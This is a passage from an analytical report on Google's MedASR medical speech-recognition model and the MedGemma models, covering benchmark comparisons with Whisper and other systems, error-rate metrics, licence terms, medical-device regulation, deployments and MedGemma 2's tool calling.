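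For a hospital whose recordings were not in MedASR's training data, 58% is therefore a better guide than 82%, and even the 58% applies only to a narrow kind of report. The lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is also much smaller on the public set, at 0.7 points, or about two words in a 300-word dictation. Without its language model, MedASR did slightly worse than Gemini. Coming this close to Gemini is still impressive for such a small model.

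To avoid penalising the other models for their formatting, Wu and colleagues removed capital letters, punctuation, filler words such as "uh" and spoken commands such as "new paragraph" before scoring. They also abbreviated units and wrote single-digit numbers as digits. Otherwise, a model that wrote "two millimeters" where the transcript had "2 mm" would get two errors for a correct answer.

So differences in layout can't explain most of the gap. Smaller differences may remain, because the published rules don't mention numbers above nine or abbreviations such as "BP" for blood pressure. MedASR, unlike Whisper, had learned how these transcribers write them. Google could settle the question by having someone read a sample of Whisper's errors and count how many change the meaning.

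Google also gave MedASR a better search method than it gave the other models. MedASR's best scores come from beam search, which keeps eight candidate texts, while Whisper and the Gemini models used greedy decoding, even though Whisper can also use beam search.

Whisper's results can depend heavily on how a developer runs it. Trelis Research's *EKA Hard* tested 16 models on 50 difficult clips of Indian-accented medical speech. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 106%, but what appears to be the same model, hosted by the company Fireworks, had a WER of 43.9%. MedASR's WER was between the two, at 62.7%. Trelis Research chose the clips partly because Whisper large-v3 did badly on them, so the 106% is a poor measure of that model's general ability.

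### MedWER: a test of medical terms

In September 2026, Behling released MedWER, a free program that measures errors on medical terms separately. It finds the medical terms in each transcript using a fixed list of 19,373 entries. Other such measures usually rely on an AI model to find them, so scores can change when that model does. Behling took the list's drug names from two Canadian databases and removed the sunscreens, disinfectants and veterinary products that Canada also registers as drugs. Diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury come from the US version of the ICD-10 classification.

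The program deletes everything that isn't on the list from both the correct transcript and the software's version, then calculates WER on what remains. It counts a multi-word term as one unit. If a doctor says "patient takes insulin glargine daily" and the software writes "lispro" instead of "glargine", the ordinary WER is one error in five words, or 20%. The medical WER is one error in one term, or 100%, which better reflects that the note names the wrong insulin.

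Behling compared MedASR with two small general models, Whisper base.en and Moonshine base, on two public speech datasets. The Eka test set has 543 short recordings of accented English with many drug names. PriMock57 has 57 mock consultations, and Behling used only the doctor's side, cut into 3,405 utterances. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which Behling calculated by randomly resampling the utterances 50,000 times.

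| Model | Eka, all words (%) | Eka, medical terms (%) | PriMock57, all words (%) | PriMock57, medical terms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedASR | 17.9 ± 2.4 | 18.6 ± 3.5 | 42.8 ± 1.0 | 24.5 ± 2.8 |
| Whisper base.en | 23.0 ± 2.9 | 30.8 ± 4.5 | 19.1 ± 0.6 | 23.4 ± 2.7 |
| Moonshine base | 22.3 ± 2.6 | 30.6 ± 4.5 | 20.2 ± 0.7 | 25.2 ± 2.8 |

On the Eka recordings, MedASR made 40% fewer errors on medical terms than Whisper base.en. The confidence intervals are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The general models' error rates were about 8 points higher on medical terms than on all words, while MedASR's were almost the same for both. This is strong independent evidence that MedASR's medical training worked, and it comes from speakers whose accents were rare in the training data.

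On the consultations, MedASR did about as well as the others on medical terms but made more than twice as many errors overall, so most of its extra errors must have been in everyday words.

MedWER wouldn't count the lost "no" in the hip example, because "no" isn't a medical term. The list also has no separate vocabulary for laboratory tests or bacteria, and it matched only 20.2% of the words human annotators had marked as medical in the Eka collection. Behling repeated the comparison with terms chosen by an AI model, and MedASR still led on Eka by more than 10 points. Behling's company is developing a commercial dictation product, but it has published the program and the list, so others can check the scores.

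The test doesn't check Google's 82% directly, because it used Whisper base.en, which has about 74 million parameters, while Google compared MedASR with large-v3, which has about 1.5 billion. EkaCare, which published the Eka recordings, reports a WER of 15.7% for Whisper large-v3 on its English test set. Behling's 17.9% for MedASR is slightly worse, but it comes from greedy decoding, without the language model. If the language model removed 12 to 15% of the errors, as it did in Google's tests, MedASR would score between 15% and 16%. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the two teams may have used different recordings and cleaned up the text differently. Still, MedASR appears to have little or no lead over Whisper large-v3 on this kind of speech.

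### Conversations: the result in reverse

Omi's *Benchmarking Speech-to-Text Models for Long-Form Medical Dialogue* ranks 42 speech models on 55 of the PriMock57 consultations, with both speakers included. MedASR came second to last, with a WER of 64.4%. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 11.9%, which is 81% fewer errors than MedASR. Google's headline claim is that MedASR makes 82% fewer errors than Whisper.

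MedASR also had an error rate of 49.7% on medical terms and 58.0% on drug names, compared with 6.0% and 13.6% for Whisper. MedASR did much worse than in Behling's test, probably because Omi used whole conversations instead of short pieces of one person's speech. MedASR was the fastest model in the ranking, at 1.2 seconds per consultation, but speed is little use with so many errors. Omi makes its own medical speech model, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. However, its evaluation code is public, and Behling's result supports the same conclusion.

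Slator reported that at launch Google recommended MedASR for both dictation and conversations between doctors and patients. The recommendation on Google's overview page now mentions only dictation.

Google's newer general models look more suitable for conversations. Omi measured a WER of 15.7% for Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model that accepts sound directly. Google's December 2026 announcement, *Introducing MedGemma 2*, offers developers a choice between MedASR and the E4B version of MedGemma 2 for clinical audio.

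### MedASR against newer speech models

Whisper large-v3 dates from 2023, and beating it is no longer unusual. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) compared more than 60 models in November 2025. The most accurate for English combined a Conformer encoder, the type MedASR uses, with a large language model that writes the text. In *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (2026), a study of German medical interviews, a compressed version of Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 12.6%. The commercial service AssemblyAI Universal, which wasn't built specifically for medicine, had a WER of 3.0%, which is 76% lower.

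Developers also have a wider choice of open-weight models. On Omi's consultations, Microsoft's VibeVoice-ASR had an error rate of 3.2% on medical terms, close to the 2.7% of the best commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro. VibeVoice has 9 billion parameters and needed about 97 seconds per consultation on a data-centre graphics card. Qwen3-ASR, with 1.7 billion parameters, took 7 seconds and had an error rate of 4.4%. EkaCare's own open-weight model, Parrotlet, scored 10.9% on the Eka recordings, although it may have an advantage on its developer's own recordings, as MedASR does in Google's tests.

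On the 50 clips from Trelis Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a WER of 15.0%, less than a quarter of MedASR's. Nvidia's Parakeet, an open-weight model with 600 million parameters, had a WER of 37.6%. This test again used MedASR outside its main purpose, on accented speech in clips that several models had found difficult.

None of these tests covers ordinary American dictation, where MedASR should be strongest. Appen's *Medical Speech-to-Text Benchmark* (2026) could have tested this, but it included neither MedASR nor Whisper large-v3. It compared seven commercial services in September on 90.5 hours of real dictation in 14 specialties. The seven included Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which Melendo Casado and Leonhard (2026) had announced a few weeks earlier in *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*.

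Appen counted how many of 30,017 clinical terms each service transcribed correctly. The best, ElevenLabs Scribe v2, got 83.4% right, and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe got 80.7%. Most of the recordings came from telephone lines, so they were harder to transcribe than Google's. Even so, the results show that large commercial services still make many errors in medical dictation. How MedASR would perform on the same recordings is unknown, though it matters to anyone choosing between a free local model and a paid service.

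### Dangerous errors and the review of 100 transcripts

A lower WER doesn't guarantee fewer dangerous mistakes. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 100 surgical case reports that one person read aloud. Two reviewers looked for errors that changed the clinical meaning without being obvious to a reader. Heidi Health, a commercial system for clinics, made 1,528 errors to Whisper's 3,337, but 89 of Heidi's were clinically significant, compared with 77 of Whisper's.

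At least one such error appeared in 44% of Whisper's transcripts and in 68% of those from Dragon Medical One, a dictation product built for medicine. The lowest rate was 30%, for a system in which GPT-5 corrected another OpenAI model's transcripts. GPT-5 fixed 51 of 89 significant errors but introduced four new ones, including "malignant" in place of "malformation". MedGemma would probably also fix some errors and introduce others if developers used it to correct MedASR's transcripts.

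O'Kane and colleagues didn't test MedASR. The only published safety check on it is Google's own review of 100 transcripts, and Google doesn't say how many errors it found. If MedASR made significant errors as often as Whisper did in the surgical study, about 44 of the 100 transcripts would contain them. Without Google's count, readers can't tell whether MedASR did better or worse than that.

A sample of this size can detect a common problem but not a rare one. If a share *p* of all transcripts contains a dangerous mistake, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one is:

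chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^100

| Transcripts with a dangerous mistake | Chance of at least one in a sample of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a mistake that occurs in one transcript in 1,000, reviewers would need to check about 3,000. Google also says it measured MedASR's error rate on medical words alone, but it hasn't published the result. A hospital could do better with its own recordings, because doctors have to correct their transcripts anyway. At 500 dictations a day, it would have 3,000 corrected examples within a week.

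## Licence, medical-device rules, applications and MedGemma 2

Google lets anyone use MedGemma and MedASR free of charge, even in commercial products, but whoever builds a product on them is responsible for it. Most of the applications described so far work with text. MedGemma 2, released on 3 December 2026, can do more with text. It can search patient records and write code for medical calculations.

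### What the licence allows

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) cover both models, and anyone who uses a model accepts them. Developers may run, copy, modify and share the models, and the terms contain no fee and no ban on commercial use. Google claims no ownership of the text the models produce. According to Google's *MedGemma* overview page, developers may pursue any use that complies with the terms.

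The conditions mostly concern passing a model on, which includes offering it as an online service. Anyone who does so must supply a copy of the terms, bind recipients to the same restrictions in an enforceable contract, mark any files they changed and, where the law requires it, seek authorisation from a health regulator. The page for litert-community's downloadable build, for example, repeats that Google's terms govern the model. The conditions also cover distillation, so a model trained to imitate MedGemma's answers is a derivative, although the answers themselves are not.

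Google calls the models "open-weight, not open-source" because, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, it has not opened all the code it used to produce the weights. The licence also doesn't meet the usual definition of open source, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, because it restricts what people can use the models for. AboutCode's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use 2024*, an entry in a public catalogue of software licences, puts the terms in the category "Proprietary Free". The sample code that comes with the models is open source, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

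A downloaded model doesn't change, but Google may end the user's right to use it by terminating the agreement. It may do so if the user breaks the terms, or if it reasonably concludes that a regulator is likely to regard Google as the manufacturer of a medical device because of what the user is doing. The user must then delete every copy, including fine-tuned versions. Google also reserves the right to restrict use remotely, though it has no obvious way to do this on a hospital computer with no internet connection.

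So a company that sells a product built on MedGemma could lose its licence because of a regulator's view of Google, even if the company has followed every other rule. This is a business risk for a product that took two years to get approved, though it hardly matters for a research project.

### Uses that Google rules out

The terms incorporate Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which Google can update. Much of it deals with crime, spam and abuse. The bans that matter to a hospital are on practising medicine without a licence, making misleading claims of expertise in health, and processing sensitive personal data without legally required consents.

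The policy also lists automated decisions in health care, but under a heading about content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead". Read literally, the item might not cover a program that sorts patients automatically without misleading anyone. A developer would be unwise to rely on that reading, and can avoid the question by leaving each decision to a clinician.

Google's guidance on MedGemma 2 is stricter than the model's licence. Google warns that users must check the model's output independently and can't use it directly as the basis for a diagnosis, a treatment recommendation or a decision about a patient's care, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026).

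The licence doesn't forbid clinical use outright, but such use may need a regulator's authorisation. It defines clinical use as any use in diagnosing or treating patients, including in a research study. The documents together permit the use of an adapted and tested product that a regulator has authorised where necessary, but don't permit a doctor to download the model and act on its answers.

Google expects the same level of validation whether a developer fine-tunes the model or only writes a better prompt. This is sensible, given how much Google's own test scores changed when its team reworded prompts. A developer who edits the prompt in a finished product should therefore repeat the tests.

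### Who answers for a product

Under the terms, developers and their users are solely responsible for what the model writes. Google supplies it "as is". If a developer's use of the model injures someone who then sues Google, the developer has to cover Google's costs. The terms also forbid any use that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device.

Device law in the United States and the European Union also puts the main duties on the company that markets a finished product for a stated medical purpose. Google offers its models as a general starting point and leaves others to define the medical purpose.

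The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals, but not software that analyses medical images. A product that uses MedGemma to look for disease on CT or MRI scans is therefore a device. A program that searches treatment guidelines may be exempt if the doctor can check the basis of each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

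In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation applies to the company that puts its name on the product. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions falls into class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong answer could do. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess products in these classes before they go on sale.

An AI product that needs a notified body's assessment under device law also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which gives its manufacturer further duties concerning training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check which date is in force. The Medical Device Regulation already applies.

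An injured patient isn't a party to Google's terms. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and in some circumstances lets people claim against the maker of a defective component. A patient might therefore have a claim against Google, and the developer would then have to reimburse Google under its contract.

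### An example: flagging bleeding on head CT

MedGemma 1.5 is a plausible starting point for a hospital program that moves head CTs with possible bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list. Google trained it on head CTs, and one of the model's three colour channels brings out fresh blood. But Google has published no separate score for bleeding, only the 61.1% average over seven conditions.

The next table assumes 1,000 head CTs, 80 of them with bleeding. The first row uses 61.1% for both sensitivity and specificity. The second uses invented figures for a good fine-tuned version.

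| Sensitivity | Specificity | Bleeds flagged | Bleeds missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61.1% | 61.1% | 49 | 31 | 358 | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 76 | 4 | 92 | 45% |

The version in the first row could do harm even if a radiologist still reads every scan. The 31 patients whose bleeding it missed would wait longer than they do now, because wrongly flagged scans would keep moving ahead of theirs. In the second row, fewer than half of the flags are right, but a radiologist can dismiss a false alarm on a head CT fairly quickly.

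To find out which row it is in, the hospital needs scans from its own emergency department, since Google's came from outpatients. The number of scans with bleeding it needs is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the expected sensitivity and *m* the acceptable margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, *n* is about 138. If 8% of head CTs show bleeding, the hospital has to collect about 1,700 consecutive scans that it did not use for fine-tuning.

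The legal requirements depend on who makes the tool. A company that sells it in the United States would probably use an existing FDA category for software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans. Such software may reorder the list of scans but may not remove any or mark a spot on the image. The company normally needs FDA clearance, which requires showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

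The rules are less clear for a hospital that builds the tool for its own doctors. The FDA exempts licensed practitioners from registration if they make devices solely for use in their own practice, but it isn't clear that this covers software for a whole hospital. In the EU, hospitals may make devices for their own use without a notified body if they meet several conditions. One is that no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs at an appropriate level. Companies already sell software that detects bleeding on head CT, so the hospital would need a good argument that those products fall short.

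Google's own rules are easy to meet here. If a radiologist reads every scan, flagged or not, the program decides only the order in which the scans are read. But if the hospital let unflagged scans go unread overnight, it would be using the tool to rule out disease, which is a different medical purpose and needs much stronger evidence.

### Applications so far

Google's MedGemma models have more than 10 million downloads, over 60,000 users, more than 1,000 derivative models and over 2,000 publications that mention them, according to 自由時報. That is about 167 downloads per user, so many of them are probably automatic, made by software that fetches the file again each time it starts. These figures don't measure how many patients the models have affected.

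A few applications have names and places attached:

| Application | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| askCPG, Malaysia | Searching clinical practice guidelines | In use |
| Pathology reports, Taiwan | Extracting data from over 30,000 reports | Analysis |
| Jacaranda Health, Tanzania | Advice on pregnancy and motherhood by text message | In use |
| AIIMS, New Delhi | Outpatient triage and skin screening | Development and evaluation |
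| EpiCast, West Africa | Detecting disease outbreaks | Competition winner |
| Sunny | Tracking skin health | Competition winner |
| FieldScreen AI | Tuberculosis screening | Competition winner |

The first two, which both use text, are examples Golden and Mahvar gave when they announced MedGemma 1.5. A product announcement is weak evidence of either system's accuracy. The two tasks also differ in how much an error matters. If the extraction in Taiwan went wrong in 2% of cases, about 600 reports would have wrong data. That would matter little for national statistics as long as the errors didn't all point the same way. A doctor in Malaysia who gets the wrong passage of a guideline may act on it the same day, though the doctor can open the guideline and check.

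Jacaranda Health, a maternal-health organisation, fine-tuned MedGemma so that its service could work in local languages. Women text their symptoms to the service, which replies with advice that nursing staff have approved. This is the clearest case of a deployed system with a built-in human check. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) names the service as PROMPTS. AIIMS, a large public hospital and medical school, is still developing its tools according to both press accounts, so Faisal goes too far in citing its work alongside PROMPTS as evidence that the models are already in use in the field. Neither article gives accuracy figures for either project.

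The three competition winners come from the MedGemma Impact Challenge, which Google launched together with MedGemma 1.5. More than 850 teams entered, and Google announced the winners on 26 March 2026, about ten weeks after the launch. That is enough time to build a good prototype but hardly enough to run a clinical trial. In its log of health models, Google gives a one-line purpose for each winner and no results.

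None of the seven is described as reading CT or MRI scans. Skin screening normally uses photographs, and tuberculosis screening normally uses chest X-rays or symptoms. The published work on MedGemma and 3D scans is research, such as the spine MRI project in *Beyond Fluency*. Other hospitals may be using the model on scans without publicizing it. But the unmodified model isn't accurate enough to give them much reason to hurry, and in the United States software that reads scans is regulated as a medical device, while a guideline search tool may not be.

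Connecting the model to a hospital's scan archive is probably a smaller obstacle. In December 2025, a month before it released MedGemma 1.5, Google added support for DICOMweb, a standard way to request scans over a network.

### MedGemma 2 and its use of tools

Mohta and Golden present MedGemma 2 as Google's most advanced open model for health AI. *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) describes it as trained to parse health records and medical literature, the areas where most of the reported changes are.

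The main addition is native tool calling. The model can write a structured request for information or a calculation, wait while the developer's software carries it out, and continue with the result. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug dose is safe for the kidneys of a 70-year-old man:

1. The model writes a query for the patient's latest creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. It can use SQL, the common database language, or FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records.
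2. The hospital's software runs the query and returns 1.8 mg/dL.
3. The model writes a short Python program that estimates kidney function.
4. The software runs the program in an isolated environment and returns the result.
5. The model answers, citing the relevant passage if the developer has supplied a guideline.

For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9, a standard formula for step 3 is:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

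This gives 142 × 0.435 × 0.647, or about 40, where healthy young adults usually have 90 or more. Running the formula on a computer avoids the mistakes a language model can easily make with such powers when it predicts the answer token by token. The weak points are now the other steps. For example, if the query returns a creatinine value from three years ago, the answer may be dangerous even though the arithmetic is correct.

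Developers could build something similar with the first MedGemma, but Google suggested leaving the tool calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs on Google's servers. In December 2025 Google also published a demonstration in which MedGemma navigated FHIR records. The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open source AI model suite for medical applications* reported a 10.8% improvement in agent-based evaluations for MedGemma 1. With MedGemma 2, a hospital can run the whole process, including the tool calls, on its own machines.

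### What the text scores show

Google tested both sizes of MedGemma 2 against the general Gemma 4 models of the same size. The figures, as 自由時報 reports them, are percentages:

| Test | MedGemma 2 26B | Gemma 4 26B | MedGemma 2 E4B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (tasks in patient records) | 86.3 | 81.3 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified (clinical formulas) | 72.8 | 66.2 | 59.1 | 37.9 |

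MedAgentBench has 300 tasks, including looking up results and placing orders. The 26B model completed 259 of them and plain Gemma 4 completed 244, a difference near the limit of what chance could produce. Even the 26B model failed about one in seven tasks, and the small model failed 140, which is too many for it to place orders without supervision.

The small model's 21-point gain on clinical formulas is much more convincing, though the model still gets four in ten wrong. Both sizes scored above 94% on an internal Google test of answering questions from supplied literature and guidelines.

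The small model's score on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, made headlines. According to Redacción Médica, it scored 82.3%, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor. Wrong answers fell from 31% to 18%. But the predecessor was built on Gemma 3 and the new model on Gemma 4, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Google's medical training and how much from the better base. Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model, had already reached 76.8%.

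The medical version also has a stricter licence. Gemma 4 is under Apache 2.0, while MedGemma 2 is under the health terms, which users must accept before downloading it from Hugging Face. A company worried about the termination clause could build on Gemma 4 26B and accept somewhat lower scores. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a research system that uses a compressed Gemma 4 26B to help identify rare diseases and takes a median of 41 seconds per patient on one data-centre graphics processor. The device rules depend on what the product is for, so choosing another licence doesn't change them.

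### Two sizes, and what they need

The 26B model is a mixture of experts. It contains many small sub-networks, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. Only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters are active at a time, so it does about as much computation per token as MedGemma 1.5. All the parameters still have to fit in memory, where they take up about 50 gigabytes at two bytes each. Google puts the total requirement at about 58 gigabytes and recommends a graphics card with at least 80 gigabytes of memory.

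The "E" in E4B stands for "effective". About 4 billion parameters count towards the computation, but the model needs about 18 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, more than twice the 8 gigabytes that MedGemma 1.5's parameters take up. Developers who switch from MedGemma 1.5 may therefore need a graphics card with more memory.

A compressed version of E4B, with parameters stored in four or eight bits, needs 4 to 5 gigabytes and runs on phones without an internet connection. Faisal lists speeds of 17 to 22 tokens per second on three recent phones. At 18 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes about 17 seconds, plus the time the phone needs to process the question. According to Faisal, Google has published no accuracy scores for this version. Compression often reduces accuracy, so the compressed version may score below 82.3% on MedQA.

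E4B can also transcribe medical dictation without a separate speech model. It accepts only finished recordings, not live dictation or consultations. MedASR is still useful because it handles live dictation and is far smaller.

### What is known about scans

Google's training data for MedGemma 2 include CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, electrocardiograms and surgical videos. But the scores reported by 自由時報 and Faisal cover only records, calculations and guidelines. Neither article gives a CT or MRI score to compare with the 65% that MedGemma 1.5 reached on MRI, or explains how the new model processes a three-dimensional scan.

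Google has validated both sizes of MedGemma 2 for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, no more than MedGemma 1.5 could handle. If Google kept its training examples as short as before, MedGemma 2 may have trained on scans with the same gaps between slices, but the input limit doesn't show whether it did.

Two studies hint that the new base model is better with images. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, the general-purpose Gemma 4 31B reached an AUROC of 0.732 on 100 chest CTs, compared with 0.707 for MedGemma 1.5. That lead is small for so few scans, and the 31B model is larger than either version of MedGemma 2. Gemma 4 26B also beat MedGemma 1.5 in the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues. A medically trained version should do at least as well, though MedGemma 1.5 itself did worse on some tests after its extra training.

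For a fair comparison, Google would have to run MedGemma 2 on the internal MRI and CT tests it used for version 1.5, with the same cases and patient histories. Developers who have fine-tuned MedGemma 1.5 on scans can make their own comparison, since they have test cases with known answers. They can't carry their fine-tuning over, because the new model has a different architecture, and a team with an authorised product would have to validate the product again after switching models.
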